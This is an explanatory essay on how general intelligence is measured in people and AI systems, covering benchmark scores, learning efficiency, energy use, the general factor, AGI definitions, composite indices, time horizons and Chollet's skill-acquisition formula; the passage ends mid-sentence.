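# How to measure general intelligence: learning efficiency, energy cost and task scores

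## What a measure of general intelligence is for

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including new ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now try to measure it in machines. They have not agreed on what to measure. Some count the tasks a system performs well. Others measure how much practice it needed, how far its learning carries over to problems unlike those it practised on, or how much energy it used. These quantities stay within a fairly narrow range among people, who have similar brains and grow up in similar ways. They differ enormously between people and AI systems, and are sometimes higher for people and sometimes for AI systems.

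OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and reports, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from so many fields that few mathematicians could come close to that score. The model is also good at games it has never seen. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compared it with members of the public on puzzle games that come without instructions. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer moves than the median person who finished them.

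No person could have learned the way such a model learns, though. Leading companies seldom publish how much text they use, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2026), reports 45 trillion tokens for a smaller model. A token is a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over seventy years would read about three billion words, roughly ten thousand times less than the model, even if some of its tokens stand for pieces of images. Frontier models also run on large groups of chips that each draw hundreds of watts, while a human brain uses about 20 watts.

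Whether Astra is "as intelligent as a human" therefore depends on the measure. A task score is how well a system performs on a fixed set of tasks, regardless of the resources it needed to reach that level. Astra's score in mathematics is far above most people's. Sample efficiency is how few examples, words, trials or moves a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill. Astra does well on this measure if we start counting when it meets a new game, but very badly if we include its training. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those the system learned from, so any claim about it has to state how different the cases were. Energy use can mean the energy used once to train a system or the energy it uses each time it performs a task, and the choice can change how the system compares with the brain.

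### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most systems that researchers now test on benchmarks are language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Much of the later training is practice on tasks with a reward for success.

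The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active weight per token. DeepSeek's model uses about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so training on 45 trillion tokens takes roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A model's weights normally don't change after training. The model can still learn a new task from the text in its input, or from notes that it writes and rereads later. This is called learning on the spot, and Astra does this in an unfamiliar game. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its moves.

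The distinction between prior knowledge and experience also matters for any measure of learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes prior knowledge as what a system brings to a task before meeting it, and experience as the new and relevant information it gathers about the task. The boundary between them depends on the question. If we ask how Astra learns a new game, its pretraining is part of its prior knowledge, and only what it sees during play is experience. If we ask how Astra came to be able to learn games at all, the trillions of tokens it was pretrained on are experience, and its prior knowledge is whatever its designers built in. The same difficulty applies to people, with evolution in place of design and childhood in place of pretraining. A good deal of the disagreement about how efficiently AI learns comes from people drawing this boundary in different places without saying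 so.

### Four uses

People want a measure of intelligence for at least four purposes: to rank systems, to track progress, to forecast, and to decide whether a system has reached some threshold. A measure that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Ranking demands the least of a measure because it needs only an order, but that order depends on the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis, on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives Anthropic's model 65 points on a composite of several benchmarks, the best of 74 models. The same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, second. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the firm's robotics test, 79 to 75, and Fable 5.2 is the most expensive of the 73 models with a listed cost, at $26.54 a task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,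 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different composite, GDPx. Sometimes a single test yields two orders. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that on one test of office work Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable 5.2 when judges compare answers head to head, while Fable 5.2 more often meets the written requirements. These differences are a problem for anyone who wants to read the ranking as an order of intelligence, though not for a buyer who knows what the model is for.

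Tracking progress requires a scale that keeps its meaning over the years and leaves room for higher scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 still separates weak models from strong ones, but a score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Kan and colleagues argue that anyone tracking frontier models should pick the domains where those models will have most impact, so their 206 tasks cover chip design, biology, law, finance and seven other fields but leave out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for following the frontier, but it would be a poor test of whether AI can do most of the work in an economy, because it deliberately omits much of the economy.

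A forecaster needs a measure that has changed regularly enough for its past to be a guide to its future. ARC-AGI-3 has not changed that way so far. Before its launch, ARC Prize expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, even on games the AI could finish. It instead found something closer to an on/off pattern, in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game's rules. A score that jumps in this way may be informative about a model today but give a forecaster very little trend to extrapolate.

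Deciding on a threshold is the hardest of the four uses and has the largest consequences. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, before its release. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. METR drew on a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic as well as test results, and from much the same evidence it could judge progress more clearly than whether the model had reached the threshold. Test conditions can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness that lets the model keep only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, so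 it would fail a 90% threshold with the first harness and pass with the second.

The choice of definition also depends on what the verdict will lead to. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition can reasonably tolerate false alarms if it is meant to trigger protective action early, but not if it settles a public or contractual dispute. According to the same paper, definitions tied to measurable trends suit forecasting, though some of them would make bad public standards.

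### Construct validity and the general factor

All four uses assume that the test measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists call this construct validity, a term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made standard in 1955 for attributes nobody can observe directly. Mathematical ability is one such attribute, so a test of it needs an argument for its validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who wants to know whether a model will be accurate in one application, and a cognitive scientist who wants to know how its mathematics resembles human mathematics. Both would say that they are measuring mathematical ability, but they need different tests.

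IQ is the oldest worked case. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even where the subjects had little in common. He proposed that every score mixes one general factor, *g*, with something peculiar to the test:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s score on test *j*, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly that test depends on *g*, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. If scores are standardised and the $e_{ij}$ terms for different tests are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48. An IQ score combines results from many tests, so the effects specific to each test partly cancel, and psychologists commonly treat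 the score as an estimate of *g*.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind has a large number of small, independent elements, and each test $j$ uses a random share $p_j$ of them. Tests $j$ and $k$ then correlate because they have some elements in common, and their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_j\, p_k}$. If one test uses 64% of the elements and the other 36%, the expected correlation is again 0.48. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman's model or Thomson's is correct.

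IQ scores predict school results quite well, and they would do so whether or not one real capacity lay behind them. It therefore helps to separate the claim that a score is useful for prediction from the claim that such a capacity exists. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the modern dispute over this capacity back to Spearman and Thomson. They call belief in it "realism", and they would drop that belief for AI and instead report how broadly and reliably a model performs.

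Another reason to be careful about giving a human IQ test to a machine is that the evidence for how to interpret the scores comes from people and does not automatically apply to machines. For example, a vocabulary test is informative about *g* in people partly because most people who take it have had similar exposure to the language. A model that has read trillions of tokens may know every word on the list, in which case its score mostly reflects how much it has read.

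AI benchmarks also have validity problems. Desai and Ho (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a standard check from psychology to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. Two tests of the same ability should put models in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Capability benchmarks often failed the second condition. A "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test could agree as closely as two reasoning tests did. One measure meant for social bias agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks.

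This may reflect a machine *g*, but it could also simply be because models with more computation and better data tend to be better at almost everything. A general factor describes how systems differ from one another, so it does not show that any one of them contains a general faculty.

### Definitions of AGI and the measures behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Precise definitions differ, and choosing one means choosing how to measure AGI. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's point that a precise replacement for a vague everyday idea can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Carnap judged such replacements by their closeness to the old idea, exactness, simplicity, and fruitfulness for further science. The three main definitions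 of AGI do well on different criteria.

| AGI as | Main proponent | What someone has to measure | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | OpenAI | Performance on paid tasks, across most occupations | How the system acquired its skills |
| Breadth of human cognitive abilities | Google DeepMind researchers; Dan Hendrycks and co-authors | A profile of scores over many abilities, against a stated group of people | How the system acquired its skills; what they are worth |
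| Human-level learning efficiency | ARC Prize | New skill gained, relative to priors and experience | Skills the system already has |

OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The natural evidence that a system meets this definition is a task score over a very wide range of jobs, or better, proof that it can replace the people who do them. EconoTimes (2026), reporting on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, observes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks, so the model's success at unfamiliar games did not settle whether it meets OpenAI's definition.

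The second family stays closest to psychometrics. Google DeepMind's researchers grade AI systems on how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence that places several broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, beneath *g*. They test whether a system matches a well-educated adult on each ability. In 2025, they found a "jagged" profile, strong in knowledge and very weak in storing long-term memories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Whether such a system qualifies as AGI depends on whether the measure averages scores, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, or requires a minimum score in each.

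ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This follows the definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency that its co-founder François Chollet proposed in 2019. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC Prize's own test, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and cover only a small part of what people can learn.

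Aguilera Briones tested a popular claim against definitions of all these kinds: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It failed under the definitions based on breadth and on learning efficiency, and the result under the economic definition was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed since. But the definitions would still count different things even if models improved.

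None of the three definitions mentions energy. "As efficiently as a human" refers to priors and experience, so a system could meet that standard while using a power station's output. Only the economic definition can account for energy, and only indirectly, because some versions require the system to do the work more cheaply than people, and electricity is part of the cost.

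## Task scores: what a high score shows and what it leaves out

Anyone who designs a task score has to choose which tasks to include and how much each should count. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to make these choices from first principles. They included every task that a computer could set and took the weights from the theory of computation. The result isn't usable as a practical test, but it is the purest form of a task score, and it makes the compromises in today's benchmarks easier to see.

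### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward. Most games, exams and jobs fit this form. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually do better.

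The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

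Each additional bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a polynomial that continues with 58 fits the same four numbers. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, though, since one with a very long description can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

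Speed of learning affects the score because an agent earns less while it is finding out what to do. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for eighty rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead. In the actual measure, rewards must shrink over time to keep the total below 1, and how fast they shrink determines which kind of learner scores higher.

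Computation and energy do not appear in the formula. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research, but separate from intelligence. The formula also leaves out everything that happened before the test, so an agent with a million years of practice gets the same score as an untrained one that behaves identically.

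We can't compute $\Upsilon$ exactly. To find $K(\mu)$, we would have to run every shorter program to check whether it also describes $\mu$, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. We can therefore lower an estimate of $K$ by searching, but in general we can't confirm that we have found the minimum. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) addresses how to turn the definition into a test that works on real agents.

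A second difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Moving to another machine changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two, but a difference of only 30 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a billion. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalls his earlier proof that for any environment there is a reference machine that favours it. For example, a machine could use a one-bit program to describe chess and require every other program to start with 31 wasted bits. Chess would then have a weight of one half, everything else together would have less than a billionth, and a chess computer would count as close to the most intelligent agent possible.

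Legg and Hutter would restrict the choice to very simple machines. They expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly capable agents, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Sixteen years later, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Even this abstract task score therefore depends partly on which machine someone chooses.

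### Ten abilities at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, give each a maximum of 10%, and define AGI as a total of 100%. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. General knowledge, for instance, has 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
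|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 57%, 30 points more than GPT-4, but it gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Both models are old by December 2026, so that score is a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

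The test has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and give examples, and graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the exact test, but two graders may well reach different totals. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, since 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, which few graduates would have.

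The total has a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding the ten scores together can hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that one very low score sharply reduces the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80 and a geometric mean of 6.3.

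The geometric mean exposes the gap, but the size of the penalty depends on an arbitrary small number. A true geometric mean of scores that include a zero is zero. The 6.3 comes from replacing the zero with 0.0001 on a 100-point scale, and replacing it with 1 would have given about 40.

### Merging benchmarks into one scale

Another approach is to estimate the difficulty of each test from the results. The research group Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to compare models over many years. This is difficult because a benchmark that challenges this year's models is too hard for older ones and soon becomes too easy for newer ones. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common. The paper's data had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a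 fifth of the possible combinations.

The solution comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took tests with each of them.

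Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also estimates the uncertainty in each value. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

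In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and soon afterwards found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, such as GPT-5's, which is 24 points lower. On a test where GPT-5 would score 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 87% if the test's slope is 0.08 and over 99% if it is 0.21. Steep benchmarks at GPT-5's level therefore no longer distinguish the best models, whose overall scores depend on a few harder tests.

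Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, since both summarise a broad capability and reveal little about particular skills. A specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The index also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines, so it will overestimate models that developers train specifically for those benchmarks.

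Another source of error is what counts as the model's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers handled prompts that Claude Fable 5's safeguards refused. Some counted a refusal as a failure, and others passed the prompt to an older model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis's composite used the older model on roughly 8% of tasks. A tester interested in Fable 5's own ability and a customer interested in the product could reasonably want different scores.

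### Time horizons

An ECI score has no natural unit. METR introduced one in early 2025, when it began to measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and takes a geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

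Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A model with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would complete about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones.

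A horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take people four hours. The model may need far more or far less time. The average includes only people who succeeded, so if slower people give up or run out of time on a hard task, their times are left out and the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical professional.

METR's estimates rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of that year. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, METR first estimated about fourteen and a half hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks were hard enough. Although METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

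When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would multiply the horizon by about 28, from a little over two hours to around sixty hours. This estimate is rough because the conversion rate comes from much weaker models.

Condensing a curve into one number also loses information. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty and using the narrowness of the curve as a measure of generality. This is useful only alongside a measure of ability level, because a system that could do only the most trivial tasks would have a very narrow curve and so would count as extremely general by their formula.

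### Why scores rise together

These composites make little sense unless scores on different kinds of task are correlated, and in practice the correlations are very strong. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single weighted sum of the five scores, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, accounted for 90% of the variance. The corresponding factor in human intelligence tests accounts for 40–60%.

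Part of this is progress, since the models date from different years and newer ones tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He cites an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found 66% among 591 models. I put more weight on their figure because Krakauer's sample of 19 models is very small, but both figures are above the usual human range.

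Composites built from different benchmarks also agree with each other. *Messier* (2026) ranks 74 models using a separate collection of tests for AI agents, and its ranking correlates at 0.84 with Epoch AI's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and its own composite across 118 model versions. The general ranking of models therefore does not depend much on the choice of benchmarks, provided the selection is broad.

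As with IQ, this correlation justifies using one score to predict another but doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Models learn from much the same internet text, and their developers work on many of the same benchmarks. Either could be the reason, without any shared capacity. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores were better evidence of general achievement than of general intelligence. A more direct test of shared capacity would be to train a model further on one subject alone and see whether it improves at the others.

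Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the second group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change.

Krakauer also finds that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he subtracts the common factor, and he takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the factor, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five remainders of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like, and his average is −0.24.

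### Can developers buy a high score?

François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer with enough training data can buy skill without giving a system any general ability to reason. The argument has four steps:

1. A task score depends only on how well a system performs at the time of the test.
2. Developers who know the tasks in advance can raise the score by building in solutions, or by training the system on more and more examples of those tasks.
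3. Neither method has to make the system any better at learning something else.
4. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ enormously in their ability to learn, and the score alone does not reveal which is the better learner.

A program's score can rise while its method of answering new questions stays the same. For instance, a very simple program can store every example it receives and answer a new question by looking up the most similar one. Its score goes up as it stores more examples.

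A system can score high on a task because its engineers built in knowledge of it or because the system practiced a great deal. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using fast search and a great deal of built-in chess knowledge. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

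Contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, is a cruder case. A model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics test may not even be good at mathematics, whereas a chess computer does play chess well. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or writing similar new ones. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time lost very little, so memorised answers did not explain their high scores. They may still have needed a vast number of similar problems to become that good, which is the possibility Chollet's argument is about.

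One reply is that a skill is just as effective if it took a lot of training to acquire. A company that needs a contract checked has no reason to care how many contracts the model trained on, and a dangerous skill is no safer because it took extensive training. Legg and Hutter take a similar view of intelligence itself, judging an agent by how well it performs in a wide range of environments, whatever is going on inside it. This is a good defence of task scores for anyone who wants to know what a system can do now, but a high score alone still doesn't show how well the system would learn something else. That matters even to the company once its work changes in ways the training didn't cover.

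The other reply is that breadth is hard to achieve. Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence on any ordinary reference machine, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

In principle, though, a large enough table of ready-made responses could come as close as we like to the highest possible score even on universal intelligence. This is because almost all the weight in the formula falls on a finite number of environments, and in each of them almost all the reward arrives within a finite number of rounds. But the table would be too large to build. With ten possible observations a round, covering just fifty rounds takes about 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

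No real system can store a separate answer for every task in a huge and varied set, so one that does well on such a set must be exploiting patterns that many of the tasks share. This makes a broad score much better evidence of generalisation than a narrow one, especially if the tasks are new to the developers as well as to the system. AI systems' proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 are hard to explain as stored answers because no proofs were known beforehand. But developers can also achieve breadth by pretraining a model on trillions of tokens about nearly every subject people write about. Such a model may generalise well and still have needed thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Its task score would be the same if it had needed only a few books.

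## Skill-acquisition efficiency: Chollet's definition

A measure can distinguish a model that needed trillions of tokens from one that needed a few books only if it includes what each system started with and how much it had to learn from. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes both, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience, and how far each task requires it to go beyond what it practised. Under this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

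Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence. In his terms, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an "intelligent system", and a trained network that plays one game is a "skill program". If an engineer scripts a chatbot's answer to every question, the chatbot is also a skill program, and the engineer's mind is the intelligent system that produced it. On this view, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is evidence that its developers at IBM were intelligent, but not that Deep Blue was.

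In the formal version, a system first practises a task by responding to situations, getting feedback on its responses and rewriting its skill program. It then stops learning, and the final version of the program responds to new situations. The program's average score on these is its skill, and the tester chooses the score above which the task counts as solved.

### Priors, experience and difficulty in bits

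Chollet measures knowledge by program length. $H(s)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $s$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $s$. Legg and Hutter write it as $K$. $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when given $r$ as input. For example, if $s$ is a random 1,000-bit password, $H(s)$ is about 1,000. If $r$ is a file containing the first 900 bits of the password, $H(s \mid r)$ is about 100.

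Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold on a task, and let $L_0$ be the learner before it has practised. The learner's prior for the task is the share of $S$ that it already has:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only knowledge relevant to a task counts towards a system's prior for that task. Memorising every railway timetable in Europe, for example, adds practically nothing to its prior for chess.

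Experience is a sum over the steps of practice:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t) \big]$$

Here $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step. Each term is the amount of relevant information in $d_t$ that is new to the learner. Noise and information the learner already knows add nothing, but information it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. If one learner picks up everything it needs in the first ten steps of a course and another takes a hundred, all hundred steps count as experience for the slower learner, but only the first ten count for the faster one.

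The last quantity is generalisation difficulty:

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid R, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

$R$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations, so $G$ is the share of the solution that neither $R$ nor the learner's prior supplies. In Chollet's example, the task is to label points on a line. The practice points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true", and one of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet describes $G$ in words as the share that $R$ explains, but his formula gives the share that $R$ leaves unexplained, and only the formula fits his examples.

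If the simplest rule that fits the practice also works in the test, $G$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Universal intelligence is nearly the opposite, since an agent does well on it by expecting the simplest pattern to continue. Chollet's reason is that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that hasn't been useful so far. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared for later life.

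The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

The threshold is $\theta_T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. $C$ is a course of practice that gets the learner to the threshold, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course, so a learner that reaches the threshold only half the time gets about half the credit.

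### An example with numbers

Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. The card player knows many similar games and starts with 800 of those bits, while the novice starts with 200. Both take the same lessons, absorb everything the first time and end up with all 1,000 bits. The card player gets 200 bits from the lessons and the novice gets 800.

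The simplest rule that fits the practice hands omits 250 of the solution's 1,000 bits, although the lessons contain them in details that the rule doesn't use. If each learner's prior is spread evenly over the solution, the card player already has 200 of the omitted bits and the novice has 50. The card player is therefore missing 50 bits, which gives a $G$ of 0.05, and the novice is missing 200, which gives a $G$ of 0.20. In a harder version of the game, the simplest rule omits 500 bits, which doubles both values. The table sets $\omega_T\theta_T$ to 1 and adds a slow novice who has to go through everything twice.

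| Learner | Prior | Experience | Score, easier game | Score, harder game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card player | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Slow novice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

All three reach the same skill, but the novice scores four times as high as the card player, because the card player's prior already covers most of what makes the game hard to generalise to. The denominator, $P + E$, is 1 for both, since everything in the final solution has to come from the prior or from the lessons. $G$ can't exceed $1 - P$, so a large prior lowers the score even when it replaces an equal amount of experience. If the card player's developers had built in exactly the bits that the simplest rule omits, its score would be zero.

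A system that already knew how to do almost everything people do would also score close to zero. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence has to involve learning. A low score is therefore no evidence that a system is incapable or safe to ignore.

### Core knowledge and human tasks

Chollet regards it as impractical to measure priors fully, so he recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. For a comparison with people, he wants the machine to start with roughly the knowledge that people have at birth. He takes his list from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke:

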